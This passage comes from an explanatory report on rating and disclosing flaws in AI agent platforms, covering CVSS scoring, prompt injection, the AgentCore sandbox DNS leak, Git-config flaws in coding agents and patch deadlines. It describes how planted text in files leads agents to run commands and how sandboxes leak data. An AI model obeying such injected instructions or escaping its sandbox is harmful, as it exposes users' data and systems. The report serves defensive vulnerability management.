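More than two-thirds of the total comes from impact. With the scope unchanged, exploitability can contribute at most 3.9 points and impact almost 5.9. For a flaw in an agent's execution environment, impact is also the part of the score that depends most on the attached account.

### What version 4.0 changed

The most important change for agents is in how analysts rate harm. Under version 3.1, they give one set of ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the scope has changed, those ratings describe whichever component is harmed most. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) removes scope and uses two sets of ratings, one for the vulnerable system and one for "subsequent systems", meaning any others harmed through it.

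For the retailer's agent, the code interpreter would be the vulnerable system. The storage bucket would be a subsequent system, because other people and programs at the retailer use it. If only the agent used the bucket, it would be part of the vulnerable system under FIRST's definition.

Version 4.0 also limits attack complexity to defences that the attacker has to get around, and moves other conditions the attack depends on, such as the timing of two events, to a new metric called attack requirements (AT). User interaction can be passive, as when someone visits a page that an attacker has altered, or active, as when someone imports a file in a particular way.

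The temporal group has become the threat group and now has only one metric, which measures how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw. Version 3.1 also allowed a lower score once the vendor had released a fix. Dropping that option seems sensible, since a fix doesn't protect a company that hasn't installed it.

Tenable's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) gives the AgentCore flaw a score of 8.4 under CVSS 4.0. The attacker needs an ordinary login, a user must actively interact, and there are no special attack requirements. Harm to the vulnerable system is rated high for confidentiality and integrity and none for availability. All three ratings for subsequent systems are none, so the vector records no harm beyond the sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), which covers a later flaw in the same function, gives the same vector and score.

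CVSS 4.0 replaces the formula in 3.1 with a table of scores. Its designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 sets of similar severity, asked experts to compare the sets, and gave each set a score. An analyst looks up the score for the flaw's set and subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst one in that set. The table is in Debian's *constants4.py*, part of a Python program that calculates CVSS scores.

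The AgentCore flaw belongs to a set with a score of 8.7. For each group of related metrics, the analyst works out a deduction from that score, based on how far the flaw has moved towards the next, less severe set. The need for a login and an active user gives a deduction of 0.85, the lack of harm to availability gives 0.34, and two other groups give 0. The average of the four is 0.30, so the flaw's score is 8.4.

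The rise from 7.3 to 8.4 comes entirely from the change of method. Tenable's page also lists a score of 8.5 under version 2, so it shows three scores for the same flaw. A security team that sorts flaws by score should therefore compare only scores from the same version.

### One flaw in several deployments

An organisation can use the environmental metrics to replace any base value with one that fits its own systems. FIRST gives the example of a service that normally runs with administrator rights. A company that runs it with reduced privileges can lower all three harm ratings from high to low.

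The table applies this to CVE-2026-12530, with everything else in the published vectors left alone.

| Deployment | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| An attached account can read and alter important data in other services | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| An attached account can read and alter a few less sensitive files | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| No account attached, and little of value in the session | 4.6 | 4.8 |
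| The attacker could already run any code in the same sandbox | 0 | 0 |

Changing the scope raises impact to 5.75 and exploitability to 2.27. Multiplying their sum by 1.08 gives 8.66, which rounds up to 8.7. In the deployment with no account, the confidentiality and integrity ratings fall to low, which reduces ISS to 0.3916 and impact to 2.51. Adding the original exploitability of 2.07 gives 4.58, which rounds up to 4.6.

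The last row could easily apply to the retailer. Its analysts can already have the agent run almost any program, so an analyst who ran a command through a package name would gain nothing. If an application let its users choose packages but not write code, the same flaw would let them run commands they otherwise couldn't. Similarly, FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives a score of 0 to a product that never calls the faulty function in a library.

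In version 4.0, the narrow account adds nothing to the score. The lookup table has no set below the one for low harm to subsequent systems, so low harm there scores the same as none. If a company cut an account's permissions from everything to a single folder, the score would fall a lot, but it wouldn't change if the company then removed the account altogether.

Some of these ratings are debatable. FIRST's guide doesn't usually count an attack on a web application's database as a change of scope if the two share credentials, and it rules out a change where a legitimate path across the boundary already exists. An agent's service account is arguably such a path, in which case the scope would be unchanged and the score would stay at 7.3 however powerful the account was. Version 4.0 largely avoids this problem because analysts rate harm to other systems directly.

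The score for the deployment with no account, a nearly empty sandbox, is also debatable. FIRST defines confidentiality impact as high if the attacker can read everything in the affected component, even if it contains almost nothing. A strict analyst might therefore keep the harm ratings at high and use the security requirements, another part of the environmental group, to record that the data is unimportant. That gives 5.2 under version 3.1. Under version 4.0 it gives 7.0 (high), whereas lowering the harm ratings gives 4.8 (medium).

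A company can also raise its score with the security requirements. If leaked forecasts would be catastrophic for the retailer, it could set the confidentiality requirement to high, which would raise the 8.7 for a powerful account to 9.1, a critical rating.

### Can a published score reflect the customer's permissions?

The main objection to using CVSS for agents is that whoever publishes the score can't know what the customer's accounts are allowed to do. The figures above support this objection, since the AgentCore flaw's rating under version 3.1 ranges from harmless to nearly critical, depending on facts that AWS doesn't have when it publishes an advisory.

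FIRST replies that the base score leaves those facts out by design. It is supposed to be the same for everyone, and each customer should adjust it. The 2019 guide states that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. To show which metrics a score uses, version 4.0 introduced the label CVSS-B for scores that use only base metrics and CVSS-BE for scores that also use environmental metrics.

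I think this is a fair answer in principle, but it leaves a problem with the base score itself.

FIRST tells analysts to assume the reasonable worst case across all deployments. Its guide adds that analysts should assume a flawed library runs with high privileges if it might. The AgentCore flaw is in a library, and customers can attach a powerful role to a code interpreter. Under this guidance, the published vector should probably have recorded harm to subsequent systems.

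The published vector is defensible because FIRST also tells analysts to stop at an outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, and AWS's default interpreter has no credentials to steal. But the guide counts the use of a stolen password when the attacker already has somewhere to use it, as an attacker inside an interpreter with a role does. If a customer's interpreter had a powerful role, the score would be 9.2, so 8.4 would not be that customer's worst case.

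Few customers seem to make the adjustment. Rapid7 (2023), which sells vulnerability management software, wrote shortly before version 4.0 came out that organisations had used only the base metrics, mainly because the optional ones take time and resources. That is one vendor's account, and practice may have improved since. But NVD, where many companies get their scores, still provides only base metrics, along with a calculator for people who want to add the rest.

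Outside rules can also encourage companies to rely on the published score. According to FIRST's 2019 guide, merchants that process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more. A merchant therefore has little reason to work out whether a flaw is really a 7.3 or an 8.7, because it has to deal with the flaw either way.

FIRST's separate *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* advises organisations that want to add their own metrics, but leaves the choice of process and tools to them. For agents, calculating a score takes a minute, and most of the work is finding out what each account can reach. A company with fifty agents on fifty accounts may need fifty scores for one flaw. If it already knows what each account can reach, it could instead sort the agents into a few groups, such as those with no account,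 a narrow account or a broad one, and score each group once.

### Flaws that depend on the model's cooperation

Prompt injection raises a different difficulty because the attack works only if the model follows the planted instruction. CVSS has no metric for this condition, so analysts have to fit it into an existing one.

CVE-2026-27966 is a flaw in Langflow's CSV Agent, a component for asking questions about a table of data. A setting that permitted dangerous code was always on, which gave the model a tool for running Python. An attacker could therefore run commands on the server through prompt injection. OSV's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026) lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.8, the highest possible with an unchanged scope. The vector has low attack complexity, no privileges required and no user interaction, the same values it would have if the attacker could run commands without going through the model.

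The table shows how the score changes under other readings. The version 4.0 figures are conversions that assume no harm to subsequent systems.

| Reading | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can expect the model to comply | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| The model may not comply (AC:H in 3.1, AT:P in 4.0) | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| A user has to bring the text to the agent (UI:R, UI:P) | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Both of the above | 7.5 | 7.7 |
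| A user has to open a hostile file, rated as a local attack (AV:L with UI:R, UI:A) | 7.8 | 8.4 |

One can reasonably argue that attack complexity is high under CVSS version 3.1 when a model follows an attacker's instructions only some of the time. The specification uses that value when an attack "cannot be accomplished at will", and it includes the similar example of an attacker who has to try repeatedly to win a race between two events.

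The argument for low complexity is that an analyst should assume the product is in a vulnerable configuration, as long as that configuration is reasonable. Langflow's maintainers don't choose which model a customer connects, so they should presumably assume one that is easy to manipulate. At the success rates in the GrantBox tests, an attacker who can freely try several times would nearly always succeed.

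Version 4.0 accounts better for an unreliable model because its attack requirements metric covers conditions that the attacker doesn't fully control and that may force several attempts. High attack complexity would fit better if the product had a built-in filter that the attacker had to evade. For the Langflow flaw, either value lowers the score by only 0.1, whereas the equivalent choice in version 3.1 lowers it by 1.7 and moves the flaw from critical to high.

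The model's compliance shouldn't count as user interaction, because CVSS version 4.0 defines that metric as participation by a human user other than the attacker. The rating depends on how the attacker's text reaches the agent. No user interaction is needed if the attacker types it into a public chatbot or emails it to an agent that reads incoming messages automatically. If an analyst has to upload the supplier's spreadsheet, that is user interaction and should be scored as such.

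FIRST's guide normally rates the attack vector of a malicious document as local, even if it arrives by email, because the program that opens it isn't attacked over the network. By the same reasoning, a poisoned spreadsheet could count as local. That reasoning is weaker for an agent on a server that accepts uploads from the internet, since the vulnerable program itself receives the file.

Prompt injection can also lower the privileges an attack requires. The published vector for the AgentCore flaw specifies a logged-in attacker. But if an agent lets its model choose package names, a supplier with no login might be able to plant a hostile name in a spreadsheet. Changing only the privileges required to "none" raises the score from 7.3 to 8.1 under CVSS 3.1, and from 8.4 to 8.5 under CVSS 4.0. FIRST recommends "none" for most flaws that rely on tricking a user, and tricking a model seems similar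 enough to follow the same advice.

### Where published scores differ

People who scored similar flaws have mostly ignored the model's unreliability. The Semantic Kernel search flaw received two scores, 10 and 9.9. A flaw with unchanged scope can't score that high, so both scorers must have decided that the harm crossed a security boundary. A score of 10 also requires low attack complexity and no user interaction, even though this attack works only if the model passes on the hostile text.

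The MS-Agent flaw has such low harm ratings that it can score 6.5 under version 3.1 only if the attack is rated as simple, needing no login and involving no other user. The published account of the attack, however, has a user asking the agent to analyse a hostile document. The flaw in Langflow's CSV Agent has the same exploitability values but scores 9.8, so the whole gap comes from how much harm the scorers expected from running commands with the agent's privileges.

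CISA also seems to think that a model is not much of an obstacle. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), CISA rates the Langflow attack as automatable, with total technical impact, and notes that a demonstration exists. NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail* (2026) had no NVD score when it was last modified, the day after publication.

These cases are too few to show how often scorers disagree, but they suggest that a security team that finds two scores for one flaw should compare the vectors before the totals. If the vectors differ on privileges, the team can usually check its own setup to see which is right. If they differ on harm, the team needs to trace what the account can access, which it can't learn from either published score.

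### A scoring system for AI agents

OWASP has proposed a system designed for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). The security company Spektion (2026) describes AIVSS as early-stage and still at version 0.8 in mid-2026.

AIVSS combines a flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score with a score for the risks that come from the agent, a multiplier for the current threat, and a factor for any protections in place. Spektion says the result reflects what an agent can do and access in a specific environment, which a published base score leaves out.

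The extra questions could be useful to a company that would otherwise never think about an agent's tools or permissions. But CVSS already has environmental metrics for local protections and a threat metric for exploitation, so a company that filled those in and then applied AIVSS could count the same fact twice. Using the plain base score in AIVSS would be safer, though any mistake in that score would carry over. If the vendor recorded no harm to subsequent systems, as with the AgentCore flaw, the agent's risk score has to compensate for that omission.

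OWASP's document also gives scores for ten general risks, including tool misuse, access control violations and manipulation of an agent's memory. These scores could help a company decide which kinds of protection to invest in. They are less useful for deciding which of two flaws to fix first, because both could count as tool misuse even if one affects an agent with no account and the other affects an agent that can read every bucket.

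It would also be worth testing whether different people give the same agent similar AIVSS scores. CVSS analysts already disagree about scope and harm, even though both have written definitions and years of examples, and an agent's autonomy or access may be harder to judge consistently. For now, a company would probably get more from CVSS 4.0 with the subsequent-system ratings filled in from its own accounts. It could keep AIVSS as a list of questions about the agent and record the answers next to the CVSS vector so that someone else can check them.

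## Reporting a flaw and agreeing whether it is one

Suppose an engineer at the retailer discovers that the agent framework builds a command from the name of an uploaded file, so a supplier could run code on the server by choosing the right name. The retailer can cut its own agent's permissions, but the framework's other users won't know they need to. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the people who can fix it, gives them time to do so, and then publishes it.

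### Choosing the recipient

The report should go to whoever can change the faulty part. For the file-name flaw, that is the framework's maintainers, and the report should be private because attackers could also read a public one.

The cloud provider handles flaws in a hosted code interpreter. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* directs people to a programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles reports for many companies. The programme covers AWS's cloud services and open-source projects. If the flaw is in another company's product, AWS contacts that company and withholds the reporter's name unless the reporter agrees to share it.

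If the only problem is that the retailer gave its agent too much access, the report should go to the retailer. AWS doesn't treat a setting as a vulnerability if an authorised customer changed it, and it prohibits researchers from testing its customers' systems. It promises not to sue good-faith researchers, but that promise doesn't bind the retailer. An outsider who notices the agent leaking forecasts should therefore tell the retailer without testing further.

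Some vendors never answer. Manifold Security, which reported a set of Git flaws in coding agents, tried to reach the makers of Hermes Agent six times through five channels. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, by the blogger paddo (2026), says nobody assessed the report. A reporter can then ask for help from a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center, which contacted ModelScope about the MS-Agent flaw. A coordinator can't force a vendor to fix anything, as that case showed, but it can publish a warning and advise users on what to do without a patch.

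### Proving the flaw without doing harm

AWS asks for reproducible steps and a realistic attack, and it may not take up a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem. It allows researchers to use only accounts they own or have written permission to use, and they must do no more than is needed to demonstrate the flaw. If they come across anyone's personal, financial or proprietary data, they must stop and report it immediately. Otherwise, they have 72 hours to report a potential problem after identifying it.

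A harmless test can provide good evidence about a flaw. To check whether one of the Git flaws still worked in Claude Code, paddo made a new folder with settings that named a script that only wrote the time to a file. When the agent opened the folder, the file stayed empty. Running Git directly in the same folder did trigger the script, which showed that the script worked and the agent hadn't run it. A report based on a test like this gives the vendor a clear result without putting anyone's data at risk.

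Vendors sometimes ask for more than minimal proof of a flaw. When BeyondTrust first told AWS that data could leave an AgentCore sandbox, AWS asked for a demonstration of full two-way control. The researchers built one using their own AWS account and invented customer records, and delivered it seven weeks after their first report. The request was understandable, since a small leak and full remote control call for different responses. But it also led to the creation of a complete attack tool, and BeyondTrust later released the code.

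### Agreeing a date

Disclosure deadlines vary, and the CVE Program doesn't require one. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days.

AWS promises a reply from a person within 24 hours and an update at least monthly, and it prefers that both sides publish at the same time. It doesn't say how many days researchers should wait before publishing, but asks them to allow a "reasonable amount of time" and to say nothing publicly until it has dealt with the flaw. Anyone who accepts those terms without naming a date could have to wait as long as AWS needs, so it is better to propose a date in the first message and say what would change it. Evidence of attacks would be a good reason to publish sooner, and a nearly finished fix would justify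 a short extension.

A fixed disclosure date can hurt users if it arrives before the patch does. The main argument for setting one anyway is that the reporter is often not the only person who knows about the flaw. Vendors closed five of Manifold's eight Git reports as duplicates, and one of those duplicated a report that had arrived the same day. Anthropic matched another of the five to an internal ticket, which its own staff may have opened, so paddo goes slightly too far in taking all five as proof that other researchers had found the same flaws. Still, if several honest people find a flaw within weeks of each other, an attacker could find it too.

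If the vendor decides there is no flaw, the reporter has much less reason to delay publication. No fix is coming, and customers may learn of the problem only if the reporter publishes.

### Getting a CVE record

The CVE Program's rules give one numbering authority, often the vendor, the first right to assign a CVE number to a flaw, but that authority can't block a number by refusing or staying silent. If the flaw is already public and the authority declines or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that one does, it must get another authority to assign a number within a further 72 hours.

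If the vendor refuses to number a flaw that is still private, the reporter's next step depends on the reason. If the vendor accepts that the flaw is a vulnerability but won't number it, the reporter can ask an authority of last resort to do so. If the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the reporter has to go through a dispute procedure. Other authorities should normally agree when a vendor says that its product has a vulnerability, but there is no such rule for denials. An authority that can't decide after an honest effort should assign the number.

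Since August 2026, an authority has also had to offer a way to request a number without terms that would restrict assigning it or publishing the record. If it doesn't, it loses its right of first refusal. A vendor that discussed numbers only under a confidentiality agreement would presumably lose that right.

A CVE record has to link to information published elsewhere, so someone must publish an advisory first. The advisory for the file-name flaw should list the affected and fixed versions, explain who could supply a hostile name, and tell users how to protect themselves until they update. The authority should publish the record within 24 hours of making the CVE number public, and must do so within 72.

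Flaws in the retailer's own agent won't normally get CVE numbers, however bad they are, because the authorities that assign the numbers shouldn't do so for products that were never available to the public.

### Why hosted services often have no number

For most of the CVE system's history, flaws in cloud services also went without numbers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, explained in an older article that the system left them out because customers don't control those services. The Alliance objected that flaws were very hard to track without numbers.

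According to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), cloud providers did not disclose some flaws because the common view was that customers with no update to install needed no further information to stay secure. This makes sense for a security team that already has too many alerts, but a customer may still want to know that its data was exposed to strangers for six months, even if the flaw has since been fixed.

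In June 2024, Microsoft began issuing CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers didn't have to act. It cited a recent change in the CVE rules, which encourage assigning a number if a flaw could cause significant harm or if outsiders need to act. Kovacs reported in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* that Google Cloud followed in November. At that point, a list kept by the security company Wiz had nearly 200 cloud security issues going back to 2008, while the CVE system had assigned more than 240,000 numbers for flaws of all kinds.

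Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* include a typical example from 2026, CVE-2026-14934. An attacker with an ordinary login could potentially have taken over other customers' code repositories in BigQuery and two related services. Google had already fixed the flaw, and customers didn't have to do anything.

Microsoft's and Google's commitments cover only critical flaws, so a less severe one in a hosted agent platform can still go unrecorded. AWS has a lower threshold, a CVSS score of 4 or more, but the product must also be available to customers. In addition, customers must need to act or assess the impact, unless the flaw is likely to become public. A researcher who intends to publish can therefore satisfy this last condition for almost any flaw, but AWS must first agree that the flaw is a valid vulnerability.

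### The AgentCore sandbox case

AWS's code interpreter for agents has a network mode called Sandbox, which AWS's documentation originally described as an isolated environment with no external access. BeyondTrust found that the mode still allowed DNS lookups, which programs use to find the address for a domain name, and that data could get out through them. The table follows BeyondTrust's timeline.

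| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the flaw, with an initial CVSS score of 8.1 |
| 4 September | AWS reproduces it |
| 20 October | BeyondTrust submits the full demonstration |
| 22 October | AWS reproduces that too and acknowledges the impact |
| 1 November | AWS puts a fix into service |
| 17 November | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix and is working on a better one |
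| 23 December | AWS decides not to fix the flaw and to change its documentation instead |
| 30 December | AWS gives the flaw a score of 7.5 and the researcher a $100 gift card |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes |
| 15 April | AWS closes the leak |

AWS handled the early stages well, reproducing the first report within three days and having a fix running after two months. It later withdrew the fix, citing only "other factors". The mode has to let programs reach S3, and AWS says it left lookups on for that purpose, so blocking them without breaking something else may have been hard.

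The December decision is harder to defend. AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that customers who wanted complete isolation should use the mode that runs the interpreter inside their own private network. But AWS had spent part of the autumn trying to stop this behaviour, and a week after declining to fix the flaw, it gave it a score of 7.5, which counts as high on the CVSS scale for vulnerabilities. BeyondTrust doesn't give the metric values behind either score, so the drop from 8.1 could reflect a different view of the attacker's access or of the harm.

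That score would also have met AWS's threshold for a CVE number. The service was public and BeyondTrust planned to publish, so by AWS's criteria the only obstacle was AWS's view that the behaviour was intended. BeyondTrust's timeline doesn't include a CVE number.

BeyondTrust waited 196 days before publishing, more than twice Project Zero's limit. It also released its attack code, so for the next 30 days anyone could download a working tool to exploit a leak that was still open. The researchers wanted other companies to test their own sandboxes. They could have helped customers nearly as much by publishing the finding and the advice to change modes without the code. But AWS had told them no fix was coming, so they had no later date to wait for.

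AWS closed the leak a month after publication and nearly five months after withdrawing its first fix. The timing suggests that publicity made a difference, though AWS hasn't publicly explained the change. Customers who look the case up now can easily conclude that the leak is still open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* came out before the fix and reports AWS's earlier position, and parts of BeyondTrust's updated article still say that AWS won't fix the flaw.

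### When a vendor says "working as intended"

Vendors who reject reports like this one usually argue that they documented the behaviour and that the customer chose the permissions that made it dangerous. Both arguments can be right. If the retailer gives an interpreter a role that can read every bucket, AWS can't know that this was a mistake, and blocking such roles would break the service for customers who need them. The CVE Program's exceptions for customers' own changes and well-known defaults show that it largely agrees.

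Researchers reply that most customers never make the choice. They accept the default account and believe what the product page says about isolation. The CVE rules support this view too, since they generally count surprising defaults as vulnerabilities. (The detailed guidance on defaults took effect only in August 2026, so neither AWS nor Google had it when they answered the reports described here.)

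When judging a case, it helps to ask what the documentation said on the day of the report and whether the customer could have chosen differently. In the AgentCore case, customers chose the interpreter's role, and BeyondTrust's most serious results depended on a role with far too much access. But the documentation promised that the mode had no external access. The CVE definition of a vulnerability includes behaviour that violates an explicit security policy, and a promise of isolation is close to one. The December change to the text gave new customers accurate information, but it didn't help a company that had picked the mode months earlier and had no reason to read the page again.

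Shparaga and Hasson reported two ways to get a service agent's token in Vertex AI, and Google answered that both were "working as intended". Google also passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed, so the answer may not have been final. The defaults hadn't changed when Shparaga and Hasson published in January 2026.

The two routes deserve different verdicts. Someone with permission to update an agent can change what code it runs, and Google can fairly call that intended. The remaining complaint about that route is the default account, which customers can replace. On the Ray cluster, a user with a read-only role could open a shell with full control of a machine. An administrator who grants a role called Viewer would not expect that, whatever the documentation says. Customers can prevent it by withholding the permissions to list and view clusters, but only if they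 know that those permissions allow more than their names suggest.

Unit 42 got a more cooperative reply about the same default account. Google rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how, and recommended that customers supply their own service account. Google has also changed how its development kit deploys agents, though Unit 42 doesn't say whether the report prompted this.

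The new documentation strengthens Google's position on agents that customers deploy from now on, although Unit 42 points out that even documented behaviour can have consequences that readers don't see. It can't settle the argument about earlier agents, because Google wrote it in response to the report. For some of Unit 42's findings, neither of Google's arguments works, because customers couldn't edit the token's broad scopes or control who could open Google's own restricted repositories.

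Whether a behavior is labelled a flaw matters less to someone running agents than to the vendor and the researcher. If the vendor says it is "working as intended", no patch is coming, so the customer has to change the account, the mode or the permission. A company that tracks only CVE records would have missed the AgentCore report if AWS never issued one, so it should also follow its providers' documentation changes and the work of researchers who study their platforms.

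### Eight Git reports and how vendors answered them

Several vendors had to judge nearly the same behaviour after Manifold reported Git flaws in the summer of 2026, so their decisions can be compared. Coding agents use Git in the background to check which files have changed, so just opening a folder with hostile Git settings can run an attacker's program. According to The Hacker News, the program runs with the user's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt.

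The table combines details from The Hacker News and paddo. Manifold retested the agents on 1 September 2026.

| Agent | Vendor's answer | State on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | Three CVE records | Fixed |
| goose | Accepted, with a CVE record | Fixed |
| Cursor | Closed as a duplicate | Fixed |
| Claude Code, at start-up | Closed as a duplicate | Fixed |
| Claude Code, cloud review feature | Closed as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open |
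| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Accepted | Open |
| Grok Build (xAI) | Closed as a duplicate of a report that xAI had marked "informative" | Open |
| Hermes Agent | No answer, though the flaw has a CVE number | Open |

Of these answers, xAI's is the closest to "working as intended", since "informative" on reporting platforms generally means that a report is useful but doesn't call for a fix. The user hasn't chosen to run anything, though vendors could argue that Git documents the setting and runs the named program by design. A prompt asking whether to trust a folder leads people to expect protection, as a sandbox's name does, but Claude Code and Hermes Agent ran the program before the user had accepted the prompt. Qwen Code ran it before the user had even logged in.

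paddo notes that Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, had the same problem in 2021. Microsoft treated it as a vulnerability, gave it a CVE number and stopped the editor from running Git until the user trusts the folder. Agents should probably not be held to a more lenient standard than editors.

The vendors' best argument is that the flaw is less severe because the victim has to receive a complete folder, for example in a zip file, and open it with the agent. That is a reason to fix a remotely exploitable flaw first, but this one is still a flaw. GitHub gave the goose flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.0, and it is the only finding with a score.

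Claude Code's history shows why agreeing on the cause also matters. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, found that the agent ran Git before the trust prompt, and Anthropic changed this in version 2.0.34, in November 2025. Manifold found the same start-up behaviour in version 2.1.193 the following June, and Anthropic fixed it again within a few versions. The cloud review feature was still vulnerable at the retest because it used a different setting. According to paddo, Anthropic removes dangerous settings at each place where the agent calls Git, so every new feature that calls Git needs the same treatment. Microsoft's approach in VS Code doesn't require anyone to remember each setting.

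Customers would have struggled to follow this from official notices. paddo found no mention of Git or the trust prompt in Anthropic's change notes for the fixed version or any later one. OpenAI published CVE records, but none appeared among the advisories in Codex's repository. A company using several of these agents would have had to check the vendors' notes, the CVE list and the press to learn which versions were safe.

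### The burden on maintainers

Coordinated disclosure relies on the recipient having time to read the report. AI tools have made it much easier to find flaws, but a person often still has to confirm each one, write a fix that breaks nothing else and release it. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers for that work.

OpenClaw published 602 advisories in the 105 days that Zhang and colleagues studied, nearly six a day, and someone had already reviewed and accepted each one. Unchecked output from scanning tools would be far worse, because only about one in eight of the findings checked in that study was a real match. A reporter who forwards such a list unread sends the maintainer about seven false matches for every real one.

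AWS already had rules against this in July 2025. It asks for one vulnerability per report, unless an attack needs several together, and counts vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause as one. People who scan AWS on a large scale must combine related findings. Anyone who sends many similar reports in quick succession can lose points on the platform, and repeat offenders can lose access to the programme. When two people report the same flaw, AWS assesses only the first report that it can fully reproduce.

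A volunteer project can't enforce rules like these as easily, so more depends on the reporter. The retailer's engineer could help by confirming that an outsider can supply the file name, checking whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere in the framework, and sending one report with a small test and a suggested fix. The test saves the maintainer the work of reproducing the flaw, and the project can keep it to catch the mistake if it comes back. Someone with fifty confirmed findings should rank them and agree on separate dates, because a single 90-day deadline would probably lead to rushed fixes or the publication of unfixed flaws.

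Vendors may also get less warning when many flaws are reported. The CVE Program's rules let numbering authorities of last resort limit their work when requests pile up, for instance by not notifying suppliers that aren't numbering authorities themselves. A small framework's maintainers could then first learn of a flaw from its public CVE record. To avoid this, a reporter should contact the maintainers before asking such an authority for a CVE number.

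## Deciding how soon to patch

There are too many flaws for the simplest patching policy to work well, which is to go by the severity score and allow a few days for a critical flaw and a few months for a medium one. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, or roughly 1,400 out of 100,000. In the OpenClaw audit, a third of the advisories were high or critical. If the share is anywhere near that for other software, a company that starts with the highest scores will spend most of its time on flaws that nobody attacks.

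The 1.4% figure is probably somewhat too low, because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers may take months to start exploiting a new flaw. But the policy would be justified only if the true figure were much higher.

Even among the flaws that attackers use, a higher severity score doesn't always mean more attacks. *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker whom the security company Sysdig watched try two flaws on the same Langflow server in June 2026. One was CVE-2026-33017, the flaw in public flows that lets anyone run code without logging in. The other, CVE-2026-55255, lets a logged-in user run someone else's flow by giving its identifier, because the server doesn't check who owns it. Clark gives the second flaw the higher score, 9.9 against 9.3, but the attacker sent only two requests to exploit it and repeatedly returned to the first.

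Clark's comparison exaggerates the gap by mixing CVSS versions. Under version 3.1, the two flaws score almost the same, at 9.9 and 9.8. Even that is misleading, because one flaw needs a login and a stolen identifier while the other needs only a network connection. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) lists the 9.9 flaw at 8.4, with attack complexity now rated high instead of low. It dates NVD's 8.4 to 8 July, the day after CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

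### The KEV catalog and exploit prediction

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers have used against real targets. A listing is good evidence that a flaw is worth an attacker's time. It is little evidence of how widely attackers use the flaw, because CISA doesn't publish details of the attacks, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

A flaw's absence from the catalog is much weaker evidence. Sysdig saw an attack on CVE-2026-55255 on 25 June, 12 days before CISA listed it. Some flaws under attack aren't listed. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a Langflow flaw that lets an outsider read files on the server, including the key that signs its login tokens. CrowdSec saw attempts to exploit it from 275 internet addresses in the second half of August. The catalog of 27 August listed six other Langflow flaws but not this one.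 The catalog also includes only flaws with CVE numbers, which many flaws in hosted services don't have.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It includes flaws with no known attacks, so it can help a company rank those that CISA hasn't listed, but its estimates shouldn't override evidence of real attacks. On 8 June, EPSS gave CVE-2026-33017 a probability of about 25%, according to thrunt's *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability* (2026). CISA had listed the flaw more than two months earlier, and by Clark's account attackers had used it thousands of times.

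The EPSS ranking was more useful there because it put the flaw above 96% of all others. But EPSS failed on a flaw in Ray, a library that splits computing jobs among machines. Exploit-Intel's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) shows an EPSS probability of 0.01% next to a note that VulnCheck had listed the flaw as exploited on 11 March 2026. Even after CISA also listed it as exploited, stack.watch's *Ray RCE via Browser Before 2.52.0 (User-Agent Bypass)* (2025) gave a probability of 0.37%, which was lower than the figure for about 70% of flaws. Attacks on this flaw pass through a developer's own browser, which may make them hard to observe from outside.

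### CISA's four questions

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells US federal civilian agencies how quickly to fix flaws. It doesn't bind anyone else, but CISA recommends the approach to other organisations. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on four questions:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
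- Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

CISA publishes its own answers on listing, automation and control for every CVE number, so an agency only has to work out whether its system is exposed. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), lists all 16 combinations of answers. They fit in a smaller table, where "plus check" means the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already got in.

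| In KEV? | Exposed? | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus check |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days, plus check | 3 days | 3 days, plus check |

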